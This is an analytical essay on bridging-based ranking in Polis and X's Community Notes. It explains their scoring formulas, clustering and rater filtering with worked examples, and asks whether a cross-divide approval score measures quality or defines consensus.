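# Bridging-Based Ranking as Evidence of Quality or as a Definition of Consensus

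## What a bridging score is and two ways to read it

Bridging-based ranking orders statements, posts or comments by how well they do among people who usually disagree with one another, instead of by the number of votes or clicks they get. Governments have used it to look for common ground in public consultations, and the social network X (formerly Twitter) uses it to decide which user-written corrections to show beneath posts.

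A town asks 200 residents whether to close its main street to cars, and they split evenly. Residents write short statements and vote on one another's. One statement reads "The council should close the street by next summer", and 96 supporters of the closure and 4 opponents approve of it. Another reads "Delivery vans should keep access before ten in the morning", and 50 people from each camp approve. Each statement has 100 approvals, so they tie on a simple count. Multiplying the two camps' approval rates, which is roughly what the consultation tool Polis does, gives the closure statement 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.04, and the van statement 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The van statement therefore ranks much higher, even though half of each camp withheld approval.

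A bridging score is any number that is high when people who usually disagree approve of the same item. To compute one, a designer needs votes or ratings and an estimate of who usually disagrees with whom. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups of people who voted alike. Community Notes, the corrections programme on X, places each rater on a scale that it infers from ratings. Neither calculation uses the wording of the item, so any connection between a high score and truth or good sense has to come from the people who voted.

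### Where the method comes from

The method is older than its name. Polis dates from 2012, and its first large trial in national policy was in Taiwan in 2015. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe one of the Taiwanese consultations, on whether Uber could legally operate there. Facilitators invited Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and the general public, and close to 2,000 people took part. After the organisers removed unclear or repetitive comments and anyone who had cast fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 comments remained. The software found two opinion groups, one for Uber and one against. They disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer and whether the company already faced enough regulation, but both strongly favoured compulsory liability insurance. Polis's report lets users sort comments by a score that ranks such points of agreement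 highest. Small and colleagues call this score group-aware consensus. It is also called group-informed consensus, the name used in the following sections.

Twitter opened a pilot called Birdwatch in 2021 and later renamed it Community Notes. Users write notes that add context to a post, other users rate the notes, and a note appears to the public only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful.

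The term comes from *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. The report contrasts the method with engagement-based ranking, in which a platform puts first whatever will most likely make a user click, comment or keep watching. Ovadya's example is the feed of a green user in a world with two parties, green and blue. Bridging-based ranking puts at the top the only post that members of both parties actively liked, even though its author is not green, and puts the most divisive post at the bottom. Ovadya knew of no perfect public example at the time, but he pointed to Birdwatch, Polis and some apparent experiments with comment ranking at Facebook as partial ones.

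In January 2023, *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) gave a more general account, which applies to anything that directs people's attention, from a social media feed to a human facilitator who decides who speaks next. It defines bridging as the degree to which such a system increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Approval from people who normally disagree, which the paper calls diverse approval, is only one signal of that. The paper also discusses survey questions, the wording of posts, and whether reactions to an item cluster at two opposite extremes. It describes YourView, an Australian site active before the 2013 federal election, as a forerunner that scored people as well as proposals. YourView gave participants more credibility when their comments won support from people who disagreed with them on the issue. Below, "bridging score" refers only to scores based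 on approval across a divide.

### Evidence or definition

Suppose the statement about vans tops the town's list, and a councillor asks what the council has learned from that.

She might hear that early access for vans is probably workable, since people who want opposite things from the street accept it. On this evidential reading, a high bridging score is a fallible sign of something else, such as accuracy, helpfulness or practicality. Ovadya and Thorburn rely on this reading when they write that approval from unexpected sources is thought to correlate with accuracy and good-faith communication. Ovadya had already suggested, with Birdwatch in mind, that bridging might help identify misinformation.

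She might instead take the score to mean that the council has learned the town's consensus, because approval from both camps is all that "consensus" means here. This is the definitional reading. Small and colleagues' reason for using Polis's score is closer to this reading. They say that the score helps to protect against a tyranny of the majority and to respect minority dissent, which is a claim about fair treatment. They don't say in that justification that statements with high scores tend to be true.

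The two readings differ in whether an item with a high score could still be the wrong item, and whether anyone could find that out. A note on X can please both left and right and still give the wrong date for a speech, and a fact-checker can discover the mistake by looking up the date, without consulting the ratings. For the Taiwanese agreement on liability insurance, an economist might argue, perhaps rightly, that compulsory insurance is bad policy, but this would show that the consensus was unwise, not that there was no consensus.

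A designer who reads a bridging score as evidence of quality should also ask whether there is an outside standard, meaning a test of the item that does not use the score. Someone may sincerely believe that cross-camp approval tracks good policy, yet have no way to judge policy except to ask the same public again. Nothing could then count against the score, and in practice the designer will treat it as a definition.

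The definitional reading also has a weaker and a stronger form, and people shift between them. In the weaker form, a high score makes something the consensus but leaves open what to do about it. This is little more than a choice about how to use the word "consensus." In the stronger form, a high score makes something the right choice for the group. That claim needs an argument beyond the arithmetic, usually one about fairness.

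A bridging score can be wrong even on the definitional reading. If consensus means agreement across the opinion groups of a whole country, 1,238 volunteers provide only an estimate of it, which can be off if too few taxi drivers heard about the consultation. The organisers in Taiwan evidently had this in mind, because they bought Facebook advertising to recruit people of both sexes and from different parts of the country. A larger or better sample would correct this kind of error, whereas on the evidential reading a score can mislead about quality even when every resident has voted.

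Ovadya and Thorburn describe a case that is difficult for both readings. Some people on the political left and some on the right are probably prejudiced against the same disadvantaged minority, so a statement of that prejudice could win approval from both sides. Someone who takes the score as evidence of moral soundness will call the statement a false positive, because it scores well but fails the outside standard. Someone who takes the score as a definition of consensus has to accept that the prejudice is the consensus and find other grounds for refusing to act on it. Those who hold the stronger form of this second reading have no such grounds, because they take the score to define what is right. Ovadya and Thorburn conclude that a designer may need further constraints on which kinds of bridging to encourage.

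### Rawls on cakes, trials and bets

Political philosophy already has terms for this difference. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result, based on whether anyone can identify the right result without first running the procedure.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake, where the fair division is assumed to be an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, after everyone else has chosen. The cutter wants as large a piece as possible, so they cut equally. People know what a fair division is before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to produce it. He thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, when much of practical interest is at stake.

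A criminal trial illustrates imperfect procedural justice. It too has a standard independent of the procedure, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no set of legal rules always leads to that result. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man or free a guilty one. Rawls stresses that such a miscarriage of justice may come from an unlucky combination of circumstances, without any human fault.

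Pure procedural justice has no separate standard for the result. In Rawls's gambling example, whatever distribution of cash people end up with after a series of fair bets is fair, or at least not unfair, provided that they bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero. *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, in its entry *Procedural justice* (2015), uses a lottery instead. It says that good outcomes make the procedure just in the cake and trial examples, while in the lottery a just procedure makes the outcome just.

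The evidential reading treats a bridging score like the verdict in a trial. A note's accuracy does not depend on how people rated it, and the ratings are fallible evidence of that accuracy. A misleading note that both camps find helpful is like an innocent man in prison, and a sound note that one camp rejects, a false negative, is like a guilty man who goes free. Both errors can happen without anyone cheating. I know of no proponent who compares bridging scores to the cake, where the procedure guarantees the right result, and that would be a strange claim to make about opinions.

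The definitional reading, at least in its stronger form, treats a bridging score like the outcome of fair bets, so the conditions of fair betting apply. For the procedure to make its result legitimate, the terms must be fair before anyone votes: people from every camp must have had a real chance to take part, no one may run extra accounts, and moderators must not remove statements because they dislike them. Rawls adds that the players must actually have made the bets. Almost any distribution of cash could have resulted from some series of fair bets, so that possibility alone does not justify it. Likewise, a designer who only predicts how residents would have voted cannot claim that a fair vote made the prediction the town's consensus, since no vote took place. On the evidential reading, predicted votes serve as well as real ones if they pick out accurate notes as reliably.

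Rawls was writing about the distribution of income and opportunity, so the fit is not exact. Gambling is a loose comparison for the weaker form of the definitional reading, because nobody could have specified beforehand the distribution of money that betting produces, whereas a pollster could check by other means whether both camps agree.

### Ranking as an incentive

The people who named the method were mostly concerned with something else, the incentives that ranking creates. Ovadya argues that platforms distribute attention, which people turn into money, status and power, so a platform's ranking rule affects what politicians and journalists choose to produce. If the rule favours outrage, they will produce more of it. Even a chronological feed has an effect of this kind, he says, since it favours those who post the most. Bridging-based ranking would reward people for material that both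 sides receive well.

A designer who aims to reduce division need not claim that high-scoring items are true or that they express a consensus. Ovadya and Thorburn say that reducing division does not mean "making everyone believe the same things". They want opponents to keep disagreeing, but less destructively and with more understanding and trust.

This use also has an outside standard, but it applies to the system over months or years and hardly at all to a single item. One way to apply it is with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate each of their country's two largest parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings measures partisan dislike, and if the ranking narrows that gap, the ranking works. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that a bridging score could rise without any such change. For example, a platform that promotes puppy videos will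 record plenty of approval across divides and do nothing for political discussion. The choice of measure is also contestable, and they cite a study in which the same intervention lowered partisan animosity and raised support for partisan violence.

Some critics reject the aim of bridging itself, arguing that sharp conflict is how some injustices end. Ovadya partly agrees, conceding that a heavy-handed version might stifle activism and advocacy that a democracy needs.

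### What a designer may change afterwards

The choice between these uses matters in practice once the result is in. Suppose the statement about vans tops the town's list, and a road engineer then shows that vans and schoolchildren would share a narrow lane every morning before ten. A council that read the score as evidence of a workable plan can drop the statement because it fails a standard independent of the score. The council can also adjust the formula to make such mistakes less likely in the next consultation.

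A council that promised to publish the town's consensus has fewer options. It may refuse to act on the statement if it does so openly and gives the engineer's report as its reason, but the statement stays at the top of the published list. Only a fault in the vote, such as duplicate accounts or a neighbourhood that never received the invitation, would justify running it again. Revising the formula at that point would change the rules after the result was known. If the council used the ranking only to make neighbours quarrel less bitterly, the engineer's finding matters for the road but gives no reason to change the ranking. To judge the ranking, the council would have to see how the next year's meetings go.

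## Scoring statements across opinion groups in Polis

The convener of a Polis consultation writes a prompt and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone. Small and colleagues say the lack of replies makes it harder to drag a discussion off topic. They advise broad prompts, such as "What problems are you facing?", because a narrow prompt, such as one about moving a meeting, leaves too little to map. Polis is poor at ranking options because an agree vote does not record how much the voter cares.

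Turning those votes into a bridging score takes several steps, and the developers made a choice at each. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines the effects of those choices, using the voting records of 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. The median conversation had 332 participants, and the largest, which the German left-wing movement Aufstehen ran in 2018, had more than 33,000.

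### From votes to a map

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote is +1, a disagree vote −1 and a pass 0. Most people skip many statements, so Polis fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote. The minimum of seven votes per person, as in the Taiwanese consultation, keeps people with few votes from bunching in the middle of the map, though Small and colleagues call the number somewhat arbitrary.

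This filling-in can be extensive. In 48 of Gelauff's conversations, the median participant voted on 93% of the statements. In another 64, which were more open-ended, the median was 15%, so a typical participant's row there consists mostly of other people's averages.

Polis next runs principal components analysis, which finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible. Polis keeps only these two, so each participant becomes a point on a flat map. In the consultation on Uber, the first direction matched the split over the company and captured 22% of the variance in the votes. The second, which seemed to track attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2%. The map on which Polis formed its groups therefore left out more than 70% of the variance. Much of that may be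 noise, but this step can also remove a smaller disagreement that cuts across the main one.

Polis then corrects for the averages, which pull people with few votes towards the centre. It multiplies each person's position by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements that person voted on, so someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes somewhat ad hoc, and they disclosed a bug that treated statements removed by moderators as if everyone had voted on them.

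### From the map to groups

Polis divides the map using k-means clustering, which needs the number of groups, K, in advance. The algorithm places K centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and compares the results by the silhouette coefficient, which is high when participants are close to their own group and far from the others. The best value of K can change back and forth as votes arrive, so Polis switches to a new value only after it has scored best four times in a row.

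*Opinion Groups*, a documentation page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, says there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. It describes k-means as very limited in the patterns it can find, but predictable and easy to interpret.

The range for the number of groups starts at two, so the method will divide even a public that has no real division. It also provides no way to determine whether a division matters. *Bridging Systems* lists as an open question how to separate deep political divides from benign ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. Community Notes uses a continuous scale, which removes the need to choose a number of groups, but it still has to infer which disagreement to measure.

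### The formula

Polis estimates each group's agreement rate for a statement as follows:

(agrees in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

Polis estimates the probability that a member of a group agrees with a statement as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), and group-informed consensus is the product of these estimates over all the groups. Votes include passes, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half, rather than undefined, when nobody in a group has voted. They also pull estimates toward one half when few people have voted, so if three people vote and all agree, the estimate is 4/5 rather than 1.

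Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and Polis has found a group of 60 and a group of 40.

| | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 48 agree: 49/62 = 0.79 | 28 agree: 29/42 = 0.69 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Statement Y | 59 agree: 60/62 = 0.97 | 16 agree: 17/42 = 0.40 | 75% | 0.39 |

A plain count barely separates the statements. The score puts X well ahead, because most of the smaller group withheld agreement from Y.

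The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. This is intended, because the metric should favour statements that 70 to 80% of every group likes over statements that a couple of large groups could push through.

The multiplication gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. If 90 people all agree with a statement and a group of ten all reject it, the score is 91/92 × 1/12, or about 0.08. Whether those ten people count as a group can therefore decide the result, and k-means is poorly suited to deciding that. Yang and Bachmann (2025) observe in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* that it often creates uneven groups or excludes outliers. To form discussion groups for a Swiss arts-funding committee, they cut a similar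 two-dimensional map into slices with nearly equal numbers of people. Grouping people this way in Polis would change every score it reports, though Yang and Bachmann weren't computing a bridging score.

### What changes when the number of groups changes

Suppose 80% of every group agrees with a statement, and the groups are large enough that the added 1 and 2 don't matter. With two groups the score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With three it is 0.51, with four 0.41 and with five 0.33. A convener who promised to publish every statement scoring above 0.5 would publish this one if Polis found three groups but not if it found four, although support is 80% either way.

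That part of the problem is easy to fix by taking the square root of a two-group score, the cube root of a three-group score and so on, which gives 0.8 each time. This does not help when a new grouping changes the order of the statements.

The ranking of X and Y can change if the group of 60 splits into groups of 40 and 20, even if nobody changes a vote. Suppose all 40 people in the first new group had agreed with X, but only 8 of the 20 in the second had, while 40 and 19 had agreed with Y. The score for X falls to 41/42 × 9/22 × 29/42, or 0.28. The score for Y falls only to 41/42 × 20/22 × 17/42, or 0.36, so Y now leads. The twelve people who had not agreed with X were a minority in the group of 60 but are a majority in the new group of 20, and that group's low agreement rate lowers the product.

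The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the metric "can vary significantly" with the groups chosen. Gelauff's data give some idea of how much the groups vary. Of the 114 conversations whose export gave a number of groups, 85 reported two. He then recomputed the number for 112 conversations from the final votes, using the same range of two to five. The result matched the reported number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33, and was lower in 9.

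The mismatch arises because each Polis update starts from the previous update's map axes, group centres and group count, so the final grouping depends partly on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived. The published data contain only the last state. Gelauff could not meaningfully recover the reported groups from them, though he also encountered several bugs in the code. Random variation in the starting point is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since repeated runs from different random starts gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases.

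He does not claim that his recomputed numbers are more correct. He compared only the number of groups, so his results don't show how often the top-ranked statements would have changed. Still, the numbers differed in 42 of 112 conversations, which is too often for an auditor to treat the reported number of groups as settled.

### Which statements get votes

The score also depends on who saw a statement, and here the software has a strong influence. Polis draws each participant's next statement at random, with odds proportional to a priority weight:

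[agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−votes/5))]²

Both rates include the added 1 and 2. Extremity is the statement's distance from the centre of the map, so statements that help tell the groups apart appear more often. The last term favours new statements. It is 9 before anyone has voted, 3 after ten votes, and close to 1 as votes accumulate.

The weight includes an agree rate but no disagree rate. Gelauff calculates that, at equal extremity, a statement with ten agree votes and no others has 121 times the weight of one with ten disagree votes and no others. At thirty votes the ratio is 961 to 1. If the first people to see a statement happen to come from the group that dislikes it, the other group may rarely see it. The score of such a statement is also based on few votes. A group that has cast three votes, all against, gives an estimated agree rate of 0.2, whereas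 thirty votes against would give 0.03.

This is how routing is supposed to work. Before January 2018 every statement had the same weight, and a bug in the source code made the weights equal again from March 2025 to July 2026. A convener who relied on the published description during that period would have been wrong about which statements participants were likely to see. The bug may have made some scores more trustworthy, since unpopular statements had as good a chance of collecting votes as popular ones. Gelauff suggests using the period as a natural experiment on the effect of routing, if someone can establish which conversations the bug affected.

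Conveners also shape the votes. In the 119 conversations, they wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began, and in the median conversation these made up 17.6% of the final set. Among statements with at least seven votes, a majority agreed with 70.1% of the conveners' opening statements and 84.2% of the participants' statements. Gelauff cannot say whether conveners pose harder questions or participants learn to write statements that are easy to agree with.

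Moderation could do more damage, since a convener might delete whatever one group dislikes. In 59 of the 115 conversations with a known moderation policy, a new statement stayed hidden until a moderator approved it. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had received at least ten votes from people other than their authors with statements in the same conversations that had similar numbers of votes. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 points lower, but disagreement was not significantly higher. Passes made up most of the gap, which would fit moderators removing statements that people found confusing or irrelevant. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison excludes statements that moderators blocked before anyone voted.

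Polis automatically records every author as agreeing with their own statement. Gelauff estimated authors' likely views from their earlier votes on similar statements, and in 18.5% of the cases he could score, the estimate pointed to disagreement. The method is rough. One automatic vote hardly matters in a large group, but it can matter in a group with only four or five votes on a statement.

### A trial against another kind of summary

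A convener may care more about whether the output serves the participants than about how stable the groups are. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, tested this in a randomised controlled trial in which a nationally representative sample judged how well a summary represented their concerns. One summary came from Polis's clustering analysis. A second used a method from computational social choice, the mathematical study of voting rules, and aimed to portray all perspectives. The third used abstract argumentation theory and aimed to keep the statements within each perspective consistent with one another. The social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's, although Venkat cautions that the method needs more theoretical work before it is fully suited to real consultations.

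*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points to the same conclusion by comparing selection algorithms on data from Remesh, another platform where people write and rate opinions. Adding constraints from social choice theory substantially improved representation, and the selected opinions still covered the range of views reasonably well with little repetition.

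Neither result shows that group-informed consensus picks the wrong statements for its own purpose. Polis's summary contains more than its consensus ranking, so Venkat's trial did not test the score in isolation. The two approaches also choose statements for different purposes. A summary meant to represent everyone can include a statement that only a minority supports, as long as other statements cover everyone else, and people who find their own concern on the list will probably feel heard. A bridging score is designed to leave that statement out. Publishing only the top of the consensus ranking would therefore not show that a consultation listened to everyone.

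### A map, and what may rest on it

Polis's makers make fairly modest claims for the score. Small and colleagues describe the output as "a kind of emergent map, generated by the population being mapped", which feeds into later stages, including face-to-face discussion in Taiwan. The Computational Democracy Project gives Polis two goals: to show participants where they stand among others and to bring out common ground or "rough consensus".

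Polis's documentation is ambiguous about what an opinion group is. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, the term can refer to an algorithm's output, to a division of participants by their responses to a few hand-picked statements, or to hypothetical "real world" types of opinion that drive people's votes. If such types exist, finding the wrong number of groups is a measurement error.

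On the evidential reading, that error is tolerable, since polls are useful despite their margins of error. A convener can check a bridging score by computing it with two, three, four and five groups and trusting the statements that rank high every time. Some statements are bound to pass because almost everyone agrees with them. If 97 of 100 people agree with a statement, any group of 20 must contain at least 17 who agree, however the software forms the groups. A statement with 75% support has no such guarantee, as X and Y showed. This check shows only that agreement across groups is robust, not that it is a sign of accuracy or good policy.

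The definitional reading has more trouble. If the consensus is whatever scores highest, the votes on X and Y contain two consensuses, one for each grouping, and no further fact settles which is the real one. A defender could answer that consensus means agreement across the real opinion types, which Polis only estimates. That is a sensible position, but it defines consensus by the types instead of the score, which makes the score evidence again.

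Alternatively, the convener could fix the groups before voting starts, for example by separating taxi drivers from Uber drivers. The result would no longer depend on the software's choice of K, but the convener would have to defend that division to people who belong to neither group or think another divide matters more. Fixing only the clustering rule in advance is a weaker remedy, because as Polis now runs, two consultations with identical final votes could report different groups if the votes arrived in a different order. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger form of the definitional reading, since participants may have consented to a procedure, but few would knowingly have agreed to let the order of votes affect the outcome.

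Revel and Pénigaud's position in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) fits neither reading neatly. They argue that a collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedures that represent it, which sounds like the definitional reading. But they also hold that every such representation is fallible and open to question, and compare it to a compass rather than a fixed survey marker that prescribes a route. They therefore warn against using these tools for binding decisions. Gelauff gives compatible but more practical advice that, after voting closes, conveners should clean the data, run their own clustering on all the votes, and state what they wanted the analysis to show.

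## Scoring notes across viewpoints in Community Notes

Community Notes places raters on a continuous scale, so unlike Polis it does not have to choose a number of groups. Its algorithm estimates how much of a note's approval the raters' positions explain, and scores the note on the rest.

At first, a note in the Birdwatch pilot passed if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable and failed if 29% or fewer were, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Contributors, the users who write and rate notes, tended to approve of notes by people on their own side, so one side could get a note passed if enough of its members rated it. On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, and a banner on the rating screen read, "Note statuses aren't reached by majority rule."

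### The model, term by term

In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the new algorithm they developed at Twitter. It uses matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict which films a subscriber will like. The data form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, where 1 marks a helpful rating and 0 an unhelpful one. Most of the table is empty. After 45 weeks of the pilot, the median note had four ratings and the median rater had given eight. The team therefore dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, which left 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters.

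For every rating in the table, the model makes a prediction:

predicted rating = general mood + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The general mood is a single number for the whole programme, and it is higher if raters overall mark notes helpful more readily. Each rater also has a leniency number, because some people approve of nearly everything. Each rater and each note has a viewpoint factor, which can be positive or negative. The predicted rating goes up if the rater's and note's factors have the same sign, because their product is positive, and goes down if the signs differ. The note intercept is the approval that these other terms do not explain, and it serves as the bridging score.

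A film service would use the whole prediction to estimate what each subscriber will enjoy. Community Notes scores each note by its intercept alone, so the score is the same for everybody.

The model's input doesn't include who is on the left or the right. A computer starts with guesses for all the numbers and adjusts them until the predictions fit the actual ratings as well as possible, so the scale is the line that best accounts for who disagreed with whom. On X this line tends to look political, but Bertani and colleagues warn against treating it as a direct measure of ideology. The Community Notes team used one line because a second barely improved predictions (the error on ratings held back for testing fell from 0.076 to 0.073) and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. Outside tests are needed to measure what is lost by leaving out a second line.

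### Why the intercept has to work harder

The computer does not look for the best fit alone. It minimises this total:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squares of the mood, the leniencies and the note intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squares of the viewpoint factors)

The last two parts are penalties that grow as the numbers move away from zero. Without them, a model with thousands of adjustable numbers and few ratings would fit chance patterns in the data. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the public ratings, points out that a note's penalty does not increase as it receives more ratings, while the weight of those ratings does, so the pull toward zero is strongest for notes with few ratings.

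The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoint factors. When a note's high ratings could be explained either by its general quality or by the viewpoints of the people who happened to rate it, the viewpoint explanation incurs the smaller penalty. A note gets a high intercept only when viewpoint cannot account for its ratings. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they valued precision over recall, preferring to miss good notes rather than show bad ones. They cited the risk to the community and to the programme's reputation.

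A note with an intercept of 0.40 or above is labeled "currently rated helpful" and appears under the post. A note at −0.08 or below is labeled "currently rated not helpful", and anything in between is labeled "needs more ratings".

### Ten ratings, worked through

In this example, a post claims that a city has halved its police budget. One contributor writes a note that disputes the figure and attacks the poster's party. Another writes a note that only links to the published budget, which shows a 4% cut. Ten people rate each note. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose every rater has a viewpoint factor of either +0.8 or −0.8, the general mood is 0.15, and everyone's leniency is zero. That leaves only each note's intercept and viewpoint factor to find.

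Nine raters at +0.8 approve of the combative note, and the only rater at −0.8 rejects it. The total is smallest when the note has a viewpoint factor of 0.63 and an intercept of 0.34. The model then predicts 0.15 + 0.34 + (0.8 × 0.63), or about 1, for the nine, and 0.15 + 0.34 − (0.8 × 0.63), or about 0, for the tenth. The viewpoint factor accounts for the split, and the intercept falls short of 0.40.

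Four of the five raters on each side approve of the plain note. Approval doesn't differ by viewpoint, so the note's viewpoint factor is zero and its intercept is 0.64. The plain note appears even though it has 80% support and the combative note has 90%. The old 84% rule would have shown the combative note instead.

The table adds two further patterns of ten ratings, using the same assumptions.

| Approval at +0.8 | Approval at −0.8 | Support | Note intercept | Bridging rule | 84% rule |
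|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.34 | does not pass | passes |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.64 | passes | does not pass |
| 10 of 10 | no raters | 100% | 0.20 | does not pass | passes |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 0.44 | passes | does not pass |

When raters sit at two equal and opposite positions, as here, the intercept is close to the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the general mood, regardless of how many people are on each side. For the combative note, the average of 100% and 0% minus 0.15 is 0.35. The penalties lower this by another 0.01, to 0.34.

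The penalties matter far more in the third row, where ten people on one side approve and nobody on the other side has rated the note. These ratings are consistent with both a good note and a partisan one, because any intercept and viewpoint factor that together predict a rating of 1 fit equally well. The penalties therefore determine the split, and their five-to-one ratio attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. If the two penalties were equal, the intercept would be about 0.5 and the note would pass.

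The combative note's result depended heavily on one person. If the lone rater at −0.8 had approved, the intercept would have been 0.82 instead of 0.34. A designer who reads the score as evidence should be uneasy about relying so much on a single rating, and X has since added further filters. An auditor should check how many raters on each side an intercept is based on, since the number alone does not show it.

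In the fourth row, all five raters on one side approve of the note and only one of five on the other side does, yet it passes. Polis multiplies the estimated agreement rates, so it would give this note 6/7 × 2/7, or 0.24, less than half the 0.51 it would give the plain note. The intercept behaves more like an average, so strong approval on one side can partly make up for weak approval on the other, by an amount that depends on the other terms. If the raters had an average leniency of 0.1, for example, the intercept would drop to about 0.35 and the note would stay hidden.

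### Removing raters and running the model again

Wojcik and colleagues ran the model twice. The first run gave every note a provisional label. Before the second run, they compared each rater's early ratings with those labels and removed raters whose ratings matched too rarely.

The comparison used only ratings on notes labeled helpful or unhelpful, and only if the rating was among a note's first five and came within 48 hours of its publication. Twitter released rating data after a 48-hour delay, so a rater could not have copied the result. To be kept, a rater needed at least one such rating and had to match the label at least 66% of the time. Raters who had written notes also needed at least five provisionally helpful notes for each unhelpful one and an average intercept of at least 0.05 across their notes. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. The second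 run, on the remaining ratings, produced the final scores for 5,787 notes.

If bridging is treated as evidence of quality, this step makes sense, because careless or hostile raters provide poor evidence. But the filter keeps raters who agreed with the initial scores, so someone who regularly spotted errors that both camps missed would lose their influence on the final scores. Comparison with an outside standard, such as a sample of notes checked by professionals, could show whether the filter removes mostly careless people.

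This step is much harder to defend if a high score is taken to define broad agreement. The second run excludes many of the people whose agreement is in question, partly because they disagreed with the result of the first.

### What the designers wanted from the score

Wojcik and colleagues, who made Birdwatch, name two goals for its notes. Notes should be "objectively informative", meaning that they cause readers to better understand the main claims in a potentially misleading post. They should also be subjectively helpful, that is, a broad cross-section of people on Twitter should find them helpful. A note can meet one goal without meeting the other. People may dismiss a well-sourced note because it is badly written or sounds combative, and a large group may welcome a misleading note because it fits what they already believe.

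The team tested both goals without using the score. To find out whether a note informs, they showed some people a post with the note and others the post alone, and asked both groups whether they agreed with the post's claim. To find out whether it seems helpful, they asked Twitter users outside the programme. The survey results were encouraging. The team also used such tests to choose the formula, comparing several families of algorithms and keeping the one that did best on the two goals. They would presumably have adopted another formula if it had done better. People treat measuring instruments this way, so the paper is a fairly clear case of the evidential reading.

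Neither goal is quite the same as accuracy. In the team's test, a note counts as informative if people who see it agree less with a post that contributors thought misleading. A persuasive but false note on a true post would also reduce agreement. Wojcik and colleagues concede that notes "are not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy" and say that the system needs careful design to keep out notes that don't improve understanding.

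They also expected errors in the other direction. Because the algorithm needs at least a few people from each side who can agree, it might fail to find good notes on the most contentious political topics, and in an extreme case it would work well only on trivial ones. They had seen good notes on contentious political and health topics, but thought the risk worth watching as the programme grew.

Baxter, Coleman and colleagues sound more confident in *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. Jay Baxter, the engineer who first led work on the algorithm, says that the mechanism "results in very accurate notes", because people who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. He thus treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. He even thinks that bridging works almost better on polarised subjects,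 because notes on them have to satisfy critics, whereas people forgive a weak source when everyone already agrees. His example of a note that succeeds on a polarised subject is one pointing out that a video shows a bombing from two years earlier and not the current conflict.

Asked about polarised issues on which no note passes, Baxter replies that a note has limited use if it has not found agreement across viewpoints. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, asks whether there is any point in showing a correct note that will not inform people, and adds that showing it may reduce trust in the system if readers think it biased. So the designers credit the score with finding accurate notes, but don't necessarily count it as a mistake when the score rejects one. Coleman's position is consistent if the goal is to inform people rather than to label every falsehood. However, a fact-checker and the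 designers could disagree over whether the same hidden note is a false negative.

Baxter's reply goes further and, taken literally, comes close to a definition, because a lack of agreement would itself make a note less useful. His point could also be read as the empirical claim that raters' rejection of a note may predict how ordinary readers will respond to it. A survey could test this by showing readers the hidden notes and checking whether some of those notes would have changed minds.

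Outside researchers often read the intercept as a measure of quality. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) describe the model as separating ideology from note quality. They object that it gives all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. The objection makes sense if the score estimates quality, since some people are better judges than others. Someone who wanted the score to express what contributors collectively think would probably see equal influence as a strength.

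### After the switch

Bertani and colleagues compared English-language Community Notes from July 2021 to September 2022, before and after the system adopted the bridging rule in February 2022. After the change, a smaller share of notes received a definite label, as one would expect from a team that preferred precision to recall. Contributors' estimated viewpoints were less sharply divided into two clusters, and their ratings of one another's notes split less cleanly into two opposing camps, but the share of hostile relationships among them rose from 32% to 39%.

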